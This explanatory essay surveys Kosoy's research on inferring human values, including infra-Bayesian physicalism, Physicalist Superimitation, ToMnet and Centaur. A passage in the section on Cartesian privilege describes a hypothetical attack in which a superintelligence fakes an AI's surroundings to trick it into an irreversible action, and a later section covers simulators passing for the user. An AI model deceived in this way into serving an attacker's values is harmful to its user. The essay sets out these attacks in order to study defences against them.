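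It is still easy to produce such questions together with their answers, by picking *y* first and computing *x* from it. In the 2016 exchange, Kosoy called a function *generatable* if a fast program can produce questions together with answers that are right on average. Her paper uses "samplable" for what seems to be the same property. Every function has an optimal predictor, but the predictor may rely on stored hints that are as hard to compute as the answers themselves. A generatable function has an optimal predictor that needs no such hints. It generates many questions with their answers, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and keeps the program with the smallest squared error.

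Kosoy's plan for inferring values has the same form as the exam, since picking a utility function and producing the behaviour is much easier than working back from the behaviour to the utility function. She concluded that her machine would infer values as well as anything could, but this doesn't tell us how well that is. If the nurse's love of excitement were as hard to infer from her behaviour as the secret bit is from a one-way function's output, the best available estimate would be 50%.

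### Whether the invented agents can pass for people

The trained program is reliable only if people resemble the agents it learned from. Christiano argued that the invented agents and their worlds would therefore have to be as sophisticated as humans acting in the real world. He strongly suspected that powerful AI would arrive before anyone could simulate anything even vaguely human-like, and so before the training examples existed, because such a simulation would itself be a powerful AI.

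Kosoy replied that the designers don't need a copy of a brain, because any machine that understands human values must already have a fairly good model of people. The invented agents only have to be as complex as the people in that model. She added that a machine without such a model would probably be much less dangerous, since it couldn't manipulate anyone. She also acknowledged that letting a machine build detailed models of people is morally risky, because the models might be able to suffer.

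Christiano thought this set the bar too low, because a machine can recognise abilities it can't reproduce. For instance, it can check that somebody has solved a Sudoku puzzle without being able to solve one the way a human does. An invented agent that never managed a Sudoku would be easy to tell from a person. The same is true of every human skill whose results are easier to check than to produce, so the machine would need most human abilities before it could invent people it couldn't tell from real ones.

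Kosoy answered that the simulator can work backwards. It can fill in a Sudoku grid first, erase most of the numbers, and give the simulated player the completed grid. In the same way, it could choose a patient's disease, derive the symptoms, and tell a simulated nurse the diagnosis, so that she would look like an expert even though the simulator can't diagnose anything.

This doesn't work for every problem. Christiano's counterexample was the task of making a large number of yes-or-no choices that together meet a random list of conditions. A simulator could build the list around a solution, but such lists look different from random ones. Kosoy objected that some random lists have no solution, so an observer can't always tell whether a solver has failed or the task was impossible. Christiano suggested using 1,000 lists, each with a two-thirds chance of being solvable, and asking for solutions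 to at least 500. On average, about 667 will be solvable, and the chance that fewer than 500 are is negligible.

Kosoy replied more generally that if a machine can't generate people with some ability, it isn't clear how it could learn to model such people at all. If it does learn to model them by generalising from simpler cases, its inference of values may plausibly generalise from simpler agents to people too. Taylor's point about feedback weakens this reply, because the machine can check its predictions of what people do but not its inferences about what they value.

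Working backwards also gives the simulated nurse the right answers but doesn't reproduce the mistakes a real nurse would make. The simulator would still need to know how often a real nurse misses a diagnosis and which diagnoses she misses. An inference about values can depend heavily on such details, as the example of walking past the doughnut shop showed.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

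Christiano agreed that Kosoy's argument was true in the limit of ever larger questions and ever more computing time, but said it had "no teeth" in practice unless the training examples were as complex as the real case.

Kosoy's recipe for building a predictor requires a great deal of computation. If it tries all programs of up to 20 bits, it tests about two million programs on 20⁴, or 160,000, examples each, which makes more than 300 billion test runs. Each further bit doubles the number of programs, and a program that could infer a person's values would surely need far more than 20 bits. Kosoy called the recipe grossly inefficient and hoped that a more practical learning algorithm would do the same job.

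She had made a similar point herself about the theory of efficient algorithms, which counts a method as efficient even if it must run for longer than the age of the universe before producing anything. This was part of her case against indirect normativity, since a goal defined by an immense simulation requires computation on that scale. Christiano answered that if arguments about the limit were good enough for her plan, they would equally support training a machine to pursue any goal that can be written in symbols, including his.

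Kosoy strongly suspected that such training was impossible for basic reasons of computational complexity. Christiano countered that people can work effectively towards abstract goals, and will gather resources or fight for their survival along the way. Kosoy thought people could do this only for special goals. For example, she argued that their intuitions about mathematical statements come from experience with proofs, so they can judge only statements that have short proofs or refutations. Christiano agreed that nobody could reliably estimate the outcome of an extremely long process of reflection, but he thought a person could still work towards that outcome reasonably well by doing what would be useful whatever it turned out to be.

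### A utility function that is too costly to use

Even if the machine inferred a complete description of the nurse's utility function, it would still have to work out how good its own proposed actions are. Christiano doubted that it always could. He imagined someone who would be very unhappy to receive a text with a secret message hidden in it. If the message is hidden well enough, no fast program can tell the text from random text.

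This utility function is generatable. A program can write some texts with hidden messages and some without, and label them all correctly because it placed the messages itself. But these labels don't help when the machine in training writes its own text, because nobody can tell whether to reward or penalise the machine for it.

Kosoy conceded that generatability was not enough and replaced it with a stronger condition that she called *sequential generatability*. A fast program must produce a situation *x*, wait for the machine to choose an action *y*, and only then return an estimate of U(x, y) that is right on average. The action now comes from the machine, so the program can't prepare the answer in advance.

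Her training plan can satisfy this condition. The program picks a utility function V, builds an agent that pursues it, records the agent's behaviour and then produces a situation. The machine receives both the recording and the situation, then acts. The program scores the action using V, which it knows because it picked V. If the program can score actions using every V in the training examples, it can also score the combined task of inferring V and acting on it.

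Christiano agreed that the plan nearly had the property Kosoy wanted. He still didn't believe that human utility functions would allow this kind of scoring, which fails for the person who hates hidden messages. Kosoy's working hypothesis was that an agent can't meaningfully have a utility function of that sort. Neither had a fully satisfying test case. Christiano admitted that hiding a message takes more work than writing random text, so a machine would have little reason to do it. Kosoy tried to construct a problem in which an honest answer is hard to find, a fake is easy to make, and the two are hard to tell apart, but she wasn't sure she had succeeded.

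Her hypothesis is easier to accept when the harm eventually becomes visible. The nurse wants a mortgage contract with no trap in the small print, and she may be unable to find a trap by reading it. But a trap that would cost her money in ten years would show up in a simulation of those years, so a program could score the contract by running one. It's less clear what the program could simulate if she cares about something that never becomes visible, such as whether a friend who is always kind to her privately despises her. People do seem to care about such things, and it would be odd if a theory of their values had to exclude them to make training efficient.

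### A network that learned to read simulated agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, on populations of simulated agents. They wanted it to learn how to model an unfamiliar agent from a few observations, without a hand-written account of how agents plan. ToMnet has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that represents its character, the second condenses what the agent has done so far in the current maze into another list, and the third uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next.

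In one experiment, agents moved around 11-by-11 mazes containing four coloured objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects, received a small penalty for every step, and planned perfectly. ToMnet was not given the rewards, but after observing an agent in one maze it could predict which object the agent would go for in another. In a variant of the experiment, a fifth of the agents had a much larger penalty per step, so they usually took the closest object. After an agent made a long trip to an object, ToMnet predicted with high confidence that it would seek the same object again. Its predictions were less confident when the agent had taken the nearest object, since the agent might only have been saving steps.

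A harder experiment used agents that were neural networks, 120 for training and 120 others for testing. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. ToMnet learned to distinguish these types by their behaviour. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one by following the wall on its right.

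The most relevant result for values is that ToMnet could predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. In some mazes, objects occasionally swapped places while the agent was too far away to see it, and the agent would then head back to where its favourite object had been. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, so it had to distinguish the actual locations of the objects from the agent's beliefs about them. It correctly predicted that the agent would go to the old location. Rabinowitz and colleagues were surprised that this worked even when the training examples contained no swaps. An observer that can't make this distinction might conclude that the agent had lost interest in its favourite object.

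The researchers described their experiments as simple. They used small mazes, and the observer could always see everything in them. To get explicit predictions of an agent's beliefs from ToMnet, they had to train it on the agents' reports of their beliefs at each step, and they noted that people give one another far less information than that. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds that ToMnet needs a large amount of training data.

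ToMnet also does not do all that Kosoy's plan requires, because it returns predictions and not utility functions. In the simplest mazes, the researchers could read an agent's favourite object directly from the agent's list of numbers, but nothing required the network to separate values from mistakes. In an early test with agents that moved at random, ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it had trained on. We would expect this from Christiano's objection, and people would be a new population for any network trained only on invented agents.

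### A model that learned from people's choices

The obvious remedy is to train on human data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, the data cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, or roughly 170 choices per person. The commentary also reports that the resulting model predicted people's behaviour better than the best specialised model for each task.

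The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well. *Not Even Wrong* objects to the original claim that Centaur is a unified model of human cognition, which its creators toned down when they published the work in a journal in 2025. The commentary describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour, but not of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that Centaur shares the mechanisms that produce it. This matters for any theory of values that uses evidence from inside the mind, because investigators could examine Centaur instead of a brain only if it made choices by the same mechanisms as people.

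Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur can stand in for a human participant and concluded that it can't yet. They compared it with the ordinary Llama models and with specialised models of each task, both on predicting behaviour and on generating it. A model that predicts somebody's next choice can use all of that person's real choices so far, whereas a model that generates a whole session has only its own earlier output to go on, so small errors can accumulate. The invented agents in Kosoy's plan have to generate behaviour well.

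Even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, it would not infer values. If the nurse picks the worse of two gambles 60% of the time, the model should assign that choice a 60% probability, and it would be equally accurate whether she misjudges the odds or enjoys the risk. Such a model would amount to a compact version of the table that Christiano's "easy" problem assumes we have.

| | Where the examples come from | What the designers know about the values behind them | What the trained system returns |
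|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's plan | Invented agents, as human-like as possible | Everything, since they chose them | A utility function |
| ToMnet | Simple agents in small mazes | Everything, but the network never sees them | Predictions of behaviour |
| Centaur | About 60,000 people | At most the goal that an experiment set | Predictions of choices |

Investigators could still learn something about people's mistakes from Centaur's data. Participants in many psychology experiments earn points or money for good answers, so their goal is roughly known, though they may also want to finish early or please the experimenter.

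### Whether human-like simulation still comes too late

Christiano's premise in 2016 was that powerful AI would come before the simulation of anything vaguely human-like. Language models have made this much less convincing, because training them on what people have written also teaches them to imitate people. Centaur, a language model with some additional training, can already predict people's choices in a wide range of experiments. If "vaguely human-like" refers to outward behaviour, the premise now looks wrong.

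His conclusion may still hold, because the training plan needs more than models that resemble people. A machine more capable than today's models might easily distinguish their imitations from real people, and then his argument about Sudoku would apply again. The plan also needs simulated people whose values the designers know, but the models that now behave like people have no known utility function, and the simulated agents with known values are very unlike people.

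Designers could try to generate training data by telling a language model to play a nurse who loves excitement, and then a nurse who wants money but misjudges the odds. They could record what each character does and label the recording with the values they had asked for. But the labels would be only as accurate as the model's imitation of such people, which is based on what people have written about themselves and each other. A program trained on these recordings would learn to recognise values as people usually portray them. That might be a useful approximation, but the program would also reproduce the mistakes people commonly make about their own motives, and the labels would not reveal those mistakes.

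More recent proposals for machines that model other minds don't remove this difficulty. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) offers a blueprint for a machine that would start with a simulation of itself, add established findings from cognitive science and neuroscience, form hypotheses about how others will behave, and revise its model based on how good its predictions and insights are. This process still wouldn't test its insights about people's values.

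### Obstacles that remain in Kosoy's programme

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists unsolved problems that apply to any machine that learns about the world while acting in it, including one that learns values. Some of the hardest involve actions that can't be undone, which she calls traps. Suppose a machine has to erase one of two disks permanently and doesn't know which one holds the nurse's only photographs of her mother. No learner can guarantee that its average shortfall will shrink to zero here, because the wrong choice leaves it worse off forever, even if it later learns which disk held them.

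When there are traps, even finding a plan that does close to the best on average, given what the machine believes, is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The result holds even if the machine is considering only a few possible worlds, each simple and without randomness. There is therefore no fast general method unless the whole family turns out to be easy, though cruder approximations may still be feasible. Kosoy also suggests starting from actions already known to be safe and using them to discover others. For a machine that serves people, this would mean asking the nurse about the disks before erasing either.

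Learning can also be slow when the world contains something like a password. A password of 20 binary digits adds only about 20 bits to the description of a world, but finding it by trial and error takes about half a million attempts on average. We therefore can't expect learning time to grow only moderately with the complexity of what there is to learn. Kosoy proposes treating the password as random, so that a learner that never guesses it doesn't count as having failed. Some preferences may be hard to learn for the same reason, if a person shows them only when offered exactly the right thing.

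Learners also do best when the truth is among the hypotheses they consider, but the real world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe it exactly. Other reasoners make this worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the calculation never ends. Theorists understand fairly well how to learn without a true hypothesis when the learner only has to predict, but much less well when it also has to act. The training plan has a similar problem, since probably no invented agent would be exactly like the nurse.

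Another difficulty is the number of situations to consider. A world of 300 objects, each in one of two states, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Planning methods with good guarantees typically need time that grows with this number. Kosoy's measure needs a frugal universal prior, and she hopes to avoid this problem by building that prior on a language that describes the world by its parts.

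Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning has already solved part of this problem in practice, and that transformers, the networks used in language models, favour simple and workable hypotheses in roughly the way her theory requires. Researchers might then be able to train a program to infer values before anyone can explain when it works, which would be a poor basis for trusting its results on people. She gives this direction a low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

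The article also outlines a machine that would infer its user's values and act on them, but Kosoy stresses that the outline specifies what the machine should maximise, not how to compute it. She hopes a feasible algorithm can approximate the specification, though she doesn't yet know the algorithm's details. She plans to study the proposal first without realistic limits on computation, then with limited memory, and finally with limited time.

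## Values that refer to the physical world

Suppose the nurse gives $20 a month to a charity that hands out mosquito nets. She cares how many people suffer from malaria, although she observes none of them. The charity's thank-you letters would mean nothing to her if she learned that it kept the money. Kosoy uses the same example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she argues that agents can value things they don't directly observe, and that humans arguably do.

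The models of agency that Kosoy starts from can't express such a value. AIXI's utility function is defined over AIXI's observations, and reinforcement learning theory makes the same assumption. If the nurse's utility function is defined over states of the world instead, a theory has to specify what those states are and how the nurse, as part of the world, can form beliefs about them and affect them. This is why Kosoy held in 2016 that a utility function over physical reality is meaningless without a theory of physicalist agents, which are agents that are part of the world they have values about. In 2023 she described two problems that such a theory has to solve, value ontology and Cartesian privilege.

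### Why an average over observations is not enough

Value ontology is the problem of what a utility function assigns its numbers to. One could try to avoid it by translating the nurse's values into values about her observations. Let u(w) be the value she places on a possible world *w*, with fewer cases of malaria counting as better. For any sequence of observations *o*, define

v(o) = the average of u(w) over the worlds in which she would observe o,

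with more weight on the worlds she finds more likely. The function *v* depends only on what she observes, so the existing theory applies to it.

Kosoy gives several reasons why this fails. Suppose the nurse's donation prevents ten cases a year if her charity is honest and none if it is a fraud. She thinks these are equally likely, and the letters look the same either way, so *v* values the donation at 5. A rival charity is certain to prevent four cases. A machine that maximises *v* will stay with her charity, and a theorem might guarantee that no other policy does better by *v*. That theorem still holds if the charity is a fraud and the machine prevents no cases when it could have prevented four. The choice may be reasonable given her beliefs, but *v* averages over a world where the charity is honest and one where it is a fraud, and she lives in only one of them. Kosoy wants guarantees about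 the particular universe an agent inhabits, and a guarantee about *v* doesn't provide one for *u*.

Averaging can also turn a simple value into a complicated one. A learning algorithm needs some assumptions about the utility function to succeed in a reasonable time. A simple assumption about a count of malaria cases is easy to make, but it is much harder to justify for the corresponding function of letters, bank statements and news reports.

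Averaging also doesn't let us say that a machine and the nurse want the same thing, because she has eyes and ears while the machine has a camera and a keyboard. Kosoy runs into this problem in a simple version of her own plan, where the machine translates its observations into the person's and then applies the person's utility function. The machine would try to give *itself* the apparent experience of a person having a good time, which is very different from a person actually having one.

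A more direct solution is to let rewards depend on hidden states, such as the number of malaria cases, and to describe how those states produce observations. Kosoy lists this as a line of research. Using hidden states makes learning harder, because an agent may never find out how much reward it got. The list of hidden states can also be wrong about the world. If it contains mosquitoes and houses but nothing smaller, it may rule out observations that physics will produce. Kosoy sees no reason why the real world should fit the categories that someone's values happen to refer to.

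### The observer's privileged position

Cartesian privilege is a problem about beliefs. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI treats a hypothesis as simple if a short program produces AIXI's observations, whereas physicists treat a theory as simple if short equations govern its particles or fields. Kosoy points out that the same physics would be extremely complicated if written as equations for the colours at each point on somebody's retina.

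To get from physics to observations, AIXI needs rules that specify where in the universe the agent is and how physical states translate into what it sees. Kosoy and Appel call these "bridge rules" in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Bridge rules make true hypotheses longer and have some strange effects. For example, if someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, it may become very unsure what happens next. "Every pixel of the camera turns black" is a very simple event in terms of pixels, so a hypothesis in which the laws of nature change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat evolution's ability to explain how agents arise as evidence for evolution.

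Kosoy and Appel also describe an attack on such a machine. They call the machine Kappa and imagine a superintelligence called Mu in a purely hypothetical universe. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings with bridge rules much simpler than the real ones. Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, so it becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is inside the simulation. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action that benefits Mu. Christiano had described an attack of this kind, and thinking about it led Kosoy to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege. A machine that falls for the attack might serve the values of whoever Mu puts in the nurse's place.

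### Whether preferences over actions are enough

Christiano was not convinced that anyone needs a theory of physicalist agents, because his version of indirect normativity only requires an imagined person to score each action the machine could take. The nurse could research both charities and give a higher score to the donation she expects to prevent more malaria, without anyone having to define a possible world.

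This avoids the problem of value ontology. Kosoy accepted that what a utility function assigns numbers to doesn't matter for a machine that only has to compute such a score, but she thought doing so might be too hard.

Christiano's method less clearly avoids Cartesian privilege. If the machine has to work out a description of the person from its own observations, it must decide which part of the universe the person is. Kosoy warned in 2016 that this could expose the machine to deceptive simulations. The risk would be smaller if the designers already had a brain scan, but they would still have to make sure the machine used it.

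### Finding the programs that the universe runs

Physicalist Superimitation (formerly PreDCA) is Kosoy's fullest attempt to turn a definition of values into a procedure. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better than that agent does. The machine considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it works out which programs the universe is running, which of those programs are agents, and which agent is its user, then infers the user's utility function and acts on it.

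The plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy described to Filan as a way to analyse learning when we can't assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory can leave some questions open, without assigning probabilities to the possible answers, and the agent prepares for the worst of the possibilities left open. Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies this theory to hypotheses that cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs.

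Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the machine doesn't know which. Its hypothesis gives a lamp a 90% chance of being red if the output is 0 and a 20% chance if the output is 1. The two predictions overlap by 30%, which is the sum of the smaller probability for red (20%) and the smaller probability for any other colour (10%). Kosoy and Appel prove that the chance that the universe is *not* running the program is at most this overlap. If the output made no difference to the lamp or to anything else, the overlap would be 100% and the hypothesis would give no reason to think that the program was running. The bridge transform is their general version of this calculation.

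The calculation requires real ignorance about the program. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, it implies that nearly every program is always running. The calculation also sets a limit in only one direction, since the machine can never be sure that a program isn't running. A closer look at the world might reveal some small feature that depends on that program.

In this framework, the nurse is a program that takes everything she has experienced so far and returns what she does next. Under a given hypothesis, the universe runs her program if her ward would look different had the program given different outputs. Her program has an output for every input, so a machine that identified it would have the whole policy that Kosoy's measure requires, including what she would do in situations she will never face. But many programs match everything the nurse has done so far and give different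 outputs in other situations. Kosoy suggests choosing between them by the length of their descriptions.

Kosoy and Appel also use programs to solve the problem of value ontology. They assign value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, values the running of certain simulations of the physics that defines diamond. If it switches from a model of the world made of atoms to one made of quantum fields, it can keep this goal as long as it finds the same computations in both. Kosoy and Appel expect human values to work in much the same way, with an implicit "theory of people" in the brain taking the place of the physics of diamond. On this account, when the nurse worries about malaria, she is worrying about which human lives the universe is computing.

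This step relies mostly on an exact definition. The definition assumes, but can't establish, that a person is a computation and that anything that carries out the same computation is the same person.

The approach also removes the need for bridge rules. A hypothesis in which physics changes whenever one particular camera goes dark now takes a long description, because a camera is complicated and has no special place in the laws of nature. Mu's attack is still possible, but its hypothesis now has a smaller advantage over the true one.

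### From programs to a user and her values

The machine scores each running program with Kosoy's measure to find which ones are agents. In Kosoy's example, if the designers instead attach sensors to the nurse's muscles, the machine might treat the sensors' signals, rather than her movements, as her actions. Scoring programs is meant to avoid this problem because it doesn't require sensors. Somebody still has to choose how high a program must score to count as an agent, and Kosoy doesn't know how the method would work for humans in practice.

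Identifying the user depends more on how the designers arrange the room. The machine has to distinguish the user from other people, animals, perhaps aliens, and possibly agents that it creates later. In an earlier version of the plan, the machine looked for every agent that could have prevented it from existing. That would include the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Kosoy considered adding a rough model of human psychology to rule out the cat, but later decided this was unnecessary.

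In the 2023 version, the machine starts up in a room with one person, who can see everything it displays while it watches them through a camera. The machine's actions quickly affect what the person observes, and the person's actions quickly affect what the machine observes. Kosoy thinks that infra-Bayesian physicalism has a natural notion of cause that the machine could use to recognise this loop. The machine discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one agent in the loop. Kosoy warns that the designers must keep other agents out of the room, and compares the risk to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist shares his teleportation machine with an insect. If a colleague walked in and read the screen, the machine might discard the true hypothesis.

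The machine then infers the user's utility function with the same measure. It considers only the user as they were before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. Physicalism adds little to this step. The formula can still choose a wrong interpretation for all the same reasons as elsewhere, and it still has to assume that the user has a utility function.

Kosoy defends that assumption with a new argument, that to ask whether a machine is safe or good, we already have to think of ourselves as having more or less definite values. She compares this with the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use without difficulty even though nobody can define it perfectly, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to consist of several agents, she would extend the theory, though she thinks the agents might cooperate so well that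 they behave as one. The comparison supports using utility functions as an approximation. But astronomers know how small their error is, and the comparison doesn't show that utility functions approximate human values well enough for a machine to maximise them.

Finally, the machine chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, scoring the outcome under each hypothesis with the utility function of that hypothesis's user. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a hypothesis in which its user is a nurse who wants a house, and 40% to one in which the user is a nurse who wants to travel. It then maximises a weighted sum of the two utility functions. This requires a common scale, which the utility functions don't have. Kosoy doubts that a sum is the best way to combine them and suggests adding a Nash bargain between the possible users, with the weighted-sum policy as the outcome if they fail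 to agree. How to combine the functions is a choice about how to treat different people's interests, and it doesn't follow from the definition of what any one person values. Kosoy leaves the case of several real users as an exercise for the reader.

### The rule that more is never worse

Under the original theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent's utility function can't count the running of a program as bad, because the agent can never be sure that the program isn't running. The theory's creators found this consequence odd. Kosoy and Appel call it the monotonicity principle. For a selfish agent, it implies that death is the worst possible outcome, that extra copies of the agent never do harm, and that only the best-off copy matters.

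This undermines the malaria example. A machine that obeyed the principle could prefer a healthy child to a sick one by placing more value on the computations in a healthy life. But it couldn't prefer a world without the sick child to the same world with that child added, however much the child suffered. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences that the principle forbids, since we can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing.

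They offered four possible responses, beginning with the one they found most plausible.

- People may not be perfect physicalists, in which case we need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
- The formalism may be wrong. One easy repair removes the principle, but it also spoils the way that hypotheses behave when someone describes the same world in more detail.
- People who seem to prefer death to some kinds of life may not be certain that death is the end.
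- We could accept the principle and its strange consequences.

They also argued that a machine that followed the principle might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would probably face only those options if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though they saw little reason for it to do so. They asked for a more careful analysis because they could easily have overlooked other failures.

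In a review of her own 2023 article, written after October 2024, Kosoy called this requirement by far the biggest issue with the framework, and therefore with Physicalist Superimitation, and pointed to a proposed solution. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* followed in April 2025 with new definitions that remove the requirement. If they work as intended, a machine can again count suffering as bad.

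### Whether the machine and its user would agree

The monotonicity principle made it hard to decide what kind of agent the user is. If people are physicalist agents, the machine can treat the nurse's values as values about computations. If they are Cartesian agents, who give their own point of view a special place, the nurse may have values that a physicalist machine can't represent exactly. In 2023 Kosoy considered either translating those values with some loss or building a machine that gives the *user's* point of view a special place. She had only an early sketch of such a machine. The new definitions remove one objection to treating people as physicalists, but they don't show that people are physicalists.

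The answer also affects whether the machine and the nurse would come to hold the same beliefs. Kosoy considers a machine aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, updated with new evidence. She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar ones and share most of their evidence.

Her argument for this uses an example in which Alice is powerful and Bob isn't. Somebody who wants to influence events has more reason to simulate Alice's experiences than Bob's, so if both are Cartesian agents, Alice will give a higher probability than Bob to being in a simulation. But if she watches Bob closely, a simulation of her experiences has to include Bob. A physicalist Bob expects to experience any simulation that runs his program, even one created to simulate Alice, so he and Alice should give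 similar probabilities to being in a simulation.

The conjecture is informal, and Kosoy mentions several ways it could fail to help. The simulation might contain a version of the user too crude to count as the same person. The machine's starting beliefs might differ from the user's, which matters when mistakes are irreversible. Finally, the conjecture applies to the nurse only if she is a physicalist agent.

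### Criticism and replies

Martin Soto wrote a plain-language summary of PreDCA in 2022, followed by a critique that Kosoy answered in the comments. Soto's most technical objection is that the theory can count a program as running when the universe isn't running it. For example, one program might search a set of axioms for a contradiction while another searches for a model, which would prove that there is no contradiction. If one succeeds, the other must fail. If the universe runs only the contradiction-finder, a different output from the model-finder would still mean a different universe, so the theory counts the model-finder as running too. Soto concluded that the theory identifies the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, rather than the programs that the universe runs.

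Kosoy answered that a program that does the same thing as an uploaded human also counts as one. Soto then imagined a room in which a computer gives a person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and a program that simulates the room and reports whether the person screams. The program's report contains the same information as the model-finder's, so he asked whether running only the model-finder would also count as running the simulated person.

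Kosoy replied that a room with a person in it involves many other computations, namely everything the person does and says. The universe contains information about all of these if the room exists, but not if the universe runs only the model-finder. Soto accepted this. The reply is convincing for people, who produce a huge number of outputs. It is less convincing for very simple minds, if there are any, because fewer outputs distinguish them from programs that merely give the same answer.

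Soto also objected that the theory doesn't define how many times the universe runs a given program. A machine can still count two patients with malaria, because their lives differ. But many people would think two exact copies of a suffering patient are worse than one, and the theory doesn't give that claim a definite meaning. Soto grants that Kosoy has valid philosophical arguments for her view, but expects users' ordinary intuitions about copies may conflict with a machine that has it built in.

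Another worry was that a simulator like Mu could respond to the machine slightly faster than the human user does, and so pass for the user. Kosoy answered that the machine accepts any agent whose loop is tight enough, not just the agent with the tightest loop. To match the evidence, a simulation has to include the user responding to the machine, so the human would still qualify. The machine would then discard the hypothesis because it contained two users. She admitted that a crude simulation of the human might not register as an agent, in which case she might also have to define "coarse-grained" agents.

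Soto suspected that there were too many possible attacks for any procedure to exclude them all. Kosoy compared her aim with cryptography, where researchers can prove, under stated assumptions, that a protocol resists every attack, although the number of possible attacks is vast. Cryptographers, however, define exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as success. Kosoy was still hoping to turn her arguments into a theorem or a well-supported conjecture.

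They also disagreed about whether a machine should fix its goal by looking at one person's past. Soto feared that the result would contain the quirks of present-day people as well as their considered values, with possibly awful consequences. Kosoy didn't think this lock-in was a meaningful concern, because if the nurse wants future generations to work out their own values, a correct utility function for her will include that preference. That is a good answer if the inference is correct, but Soto was concerned that the measure might not distinguish quirks from values.

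### Reading preferences from a physical pattern

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) offers another definition that applies to physical systems. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To state this view exactly, Oesterheld needed to define what any physical object prefers. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose states change by fixed rules, so agents can only be patterns in the grid.

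He imagines that somebody chose a pattern in order to maximise a utility function *u*, then asks how likely each *u* is, given the pattern. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern).

P(u) is higher for simple utility functions. P(pattern | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have picked this pattern.

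For example, suppose that some part of the grid could contain any of eight patterns, and that there are three candidate utility functions, each with a made-up starting probability. The first is goal A, which only the actual pattern serves well. The second is goal B, which four patterns, including the actual one, serve equally well. Under the third, the chooser is indifferent and picks at random.

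| Candidate | Starting probability | Chance of picking this pattern | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Goal B | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0.075 | 30% |
| Indifference | 0.6 | 1/8 | 0.075 | 30% |

Goal A started as the least likely but ends up the most likely because so few patterns serve it. If the pattern served neither goal, indifference would get all the probability. Kosoy's measure similarly favours goals that are simple to describe and hard to achieve by accident.

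But Oesterheld adds up the preferences of every pattern at every moment, weighted by these probabilities, so he doesn't need to decide which patterns are agents. He relies on rocks and dust turning out to be indifferent. His utility functions also assign numbers to whole histories of the grid, so a pattern can have preferences about cells it never interacts with. This makes it easy to express the nurse's concern about malaria.

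Oesterheld's definition would have more trouble with the nurse's lottery tickets. Someone who wanted to make money and could choose any pattern would be unlikely to choose a nurse who misjudges the odds, so under this definition her false belief is evidence that she isn't trying to make money. Kosoy's formula infers beliefs together with goals, so it can attribute the mistake to her beliefs instead. Oesterheld allows the chooser to be only approximately rational, but doesn't specify which mistakes this covers.

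A different problem is that the sum over all patterns includes every finite set of cells, so it would count the nurse's brain, her brain without one cell, and her whole body with and without a shoe. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total.

He acknowledges the other limits. Nobody can compute the formula, even for a simulated grid. Applying it to the real world would require translating it into the laws of physics and knowing the state of every particle. He doesn't fully specify the probabilities it depends on, and specifying how a rational chooser behaves seems to require solving disputed questions in decision theory. The infinite sum may have no definite value, although one can sometimes still compare two histories. Like Kosoy's, his definition shows that values about the physical world can have an exact meaning, but it doesn't provide a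 way to find out what anybody values.

### How far the programme has come

In 2023 Kosoy called Physicalist Superimitation an "informal model", meaning it was inspired by mathematical ideas but wasn't yet rigorous. Some of its parts are much more developed than others.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Which programs the universe runs | Exact definition, with more than a dozen proved properties, originally for finite sets only |
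| Agreement with ordinary theory when an agent really is separate from its environment | Proved under certain conditions |
| How an agent compares the policies it could follow | Tentative definition, with one supporting result in the original article |
| Values that count some computations as bad | New definitions in 2025 |
| Which programs are agents | Tentative measure; no rule for where to set the threshold |
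| Which agent is the user | Informal description |
| A single utility function for a very capable agent | Conjecture; the first version was false |
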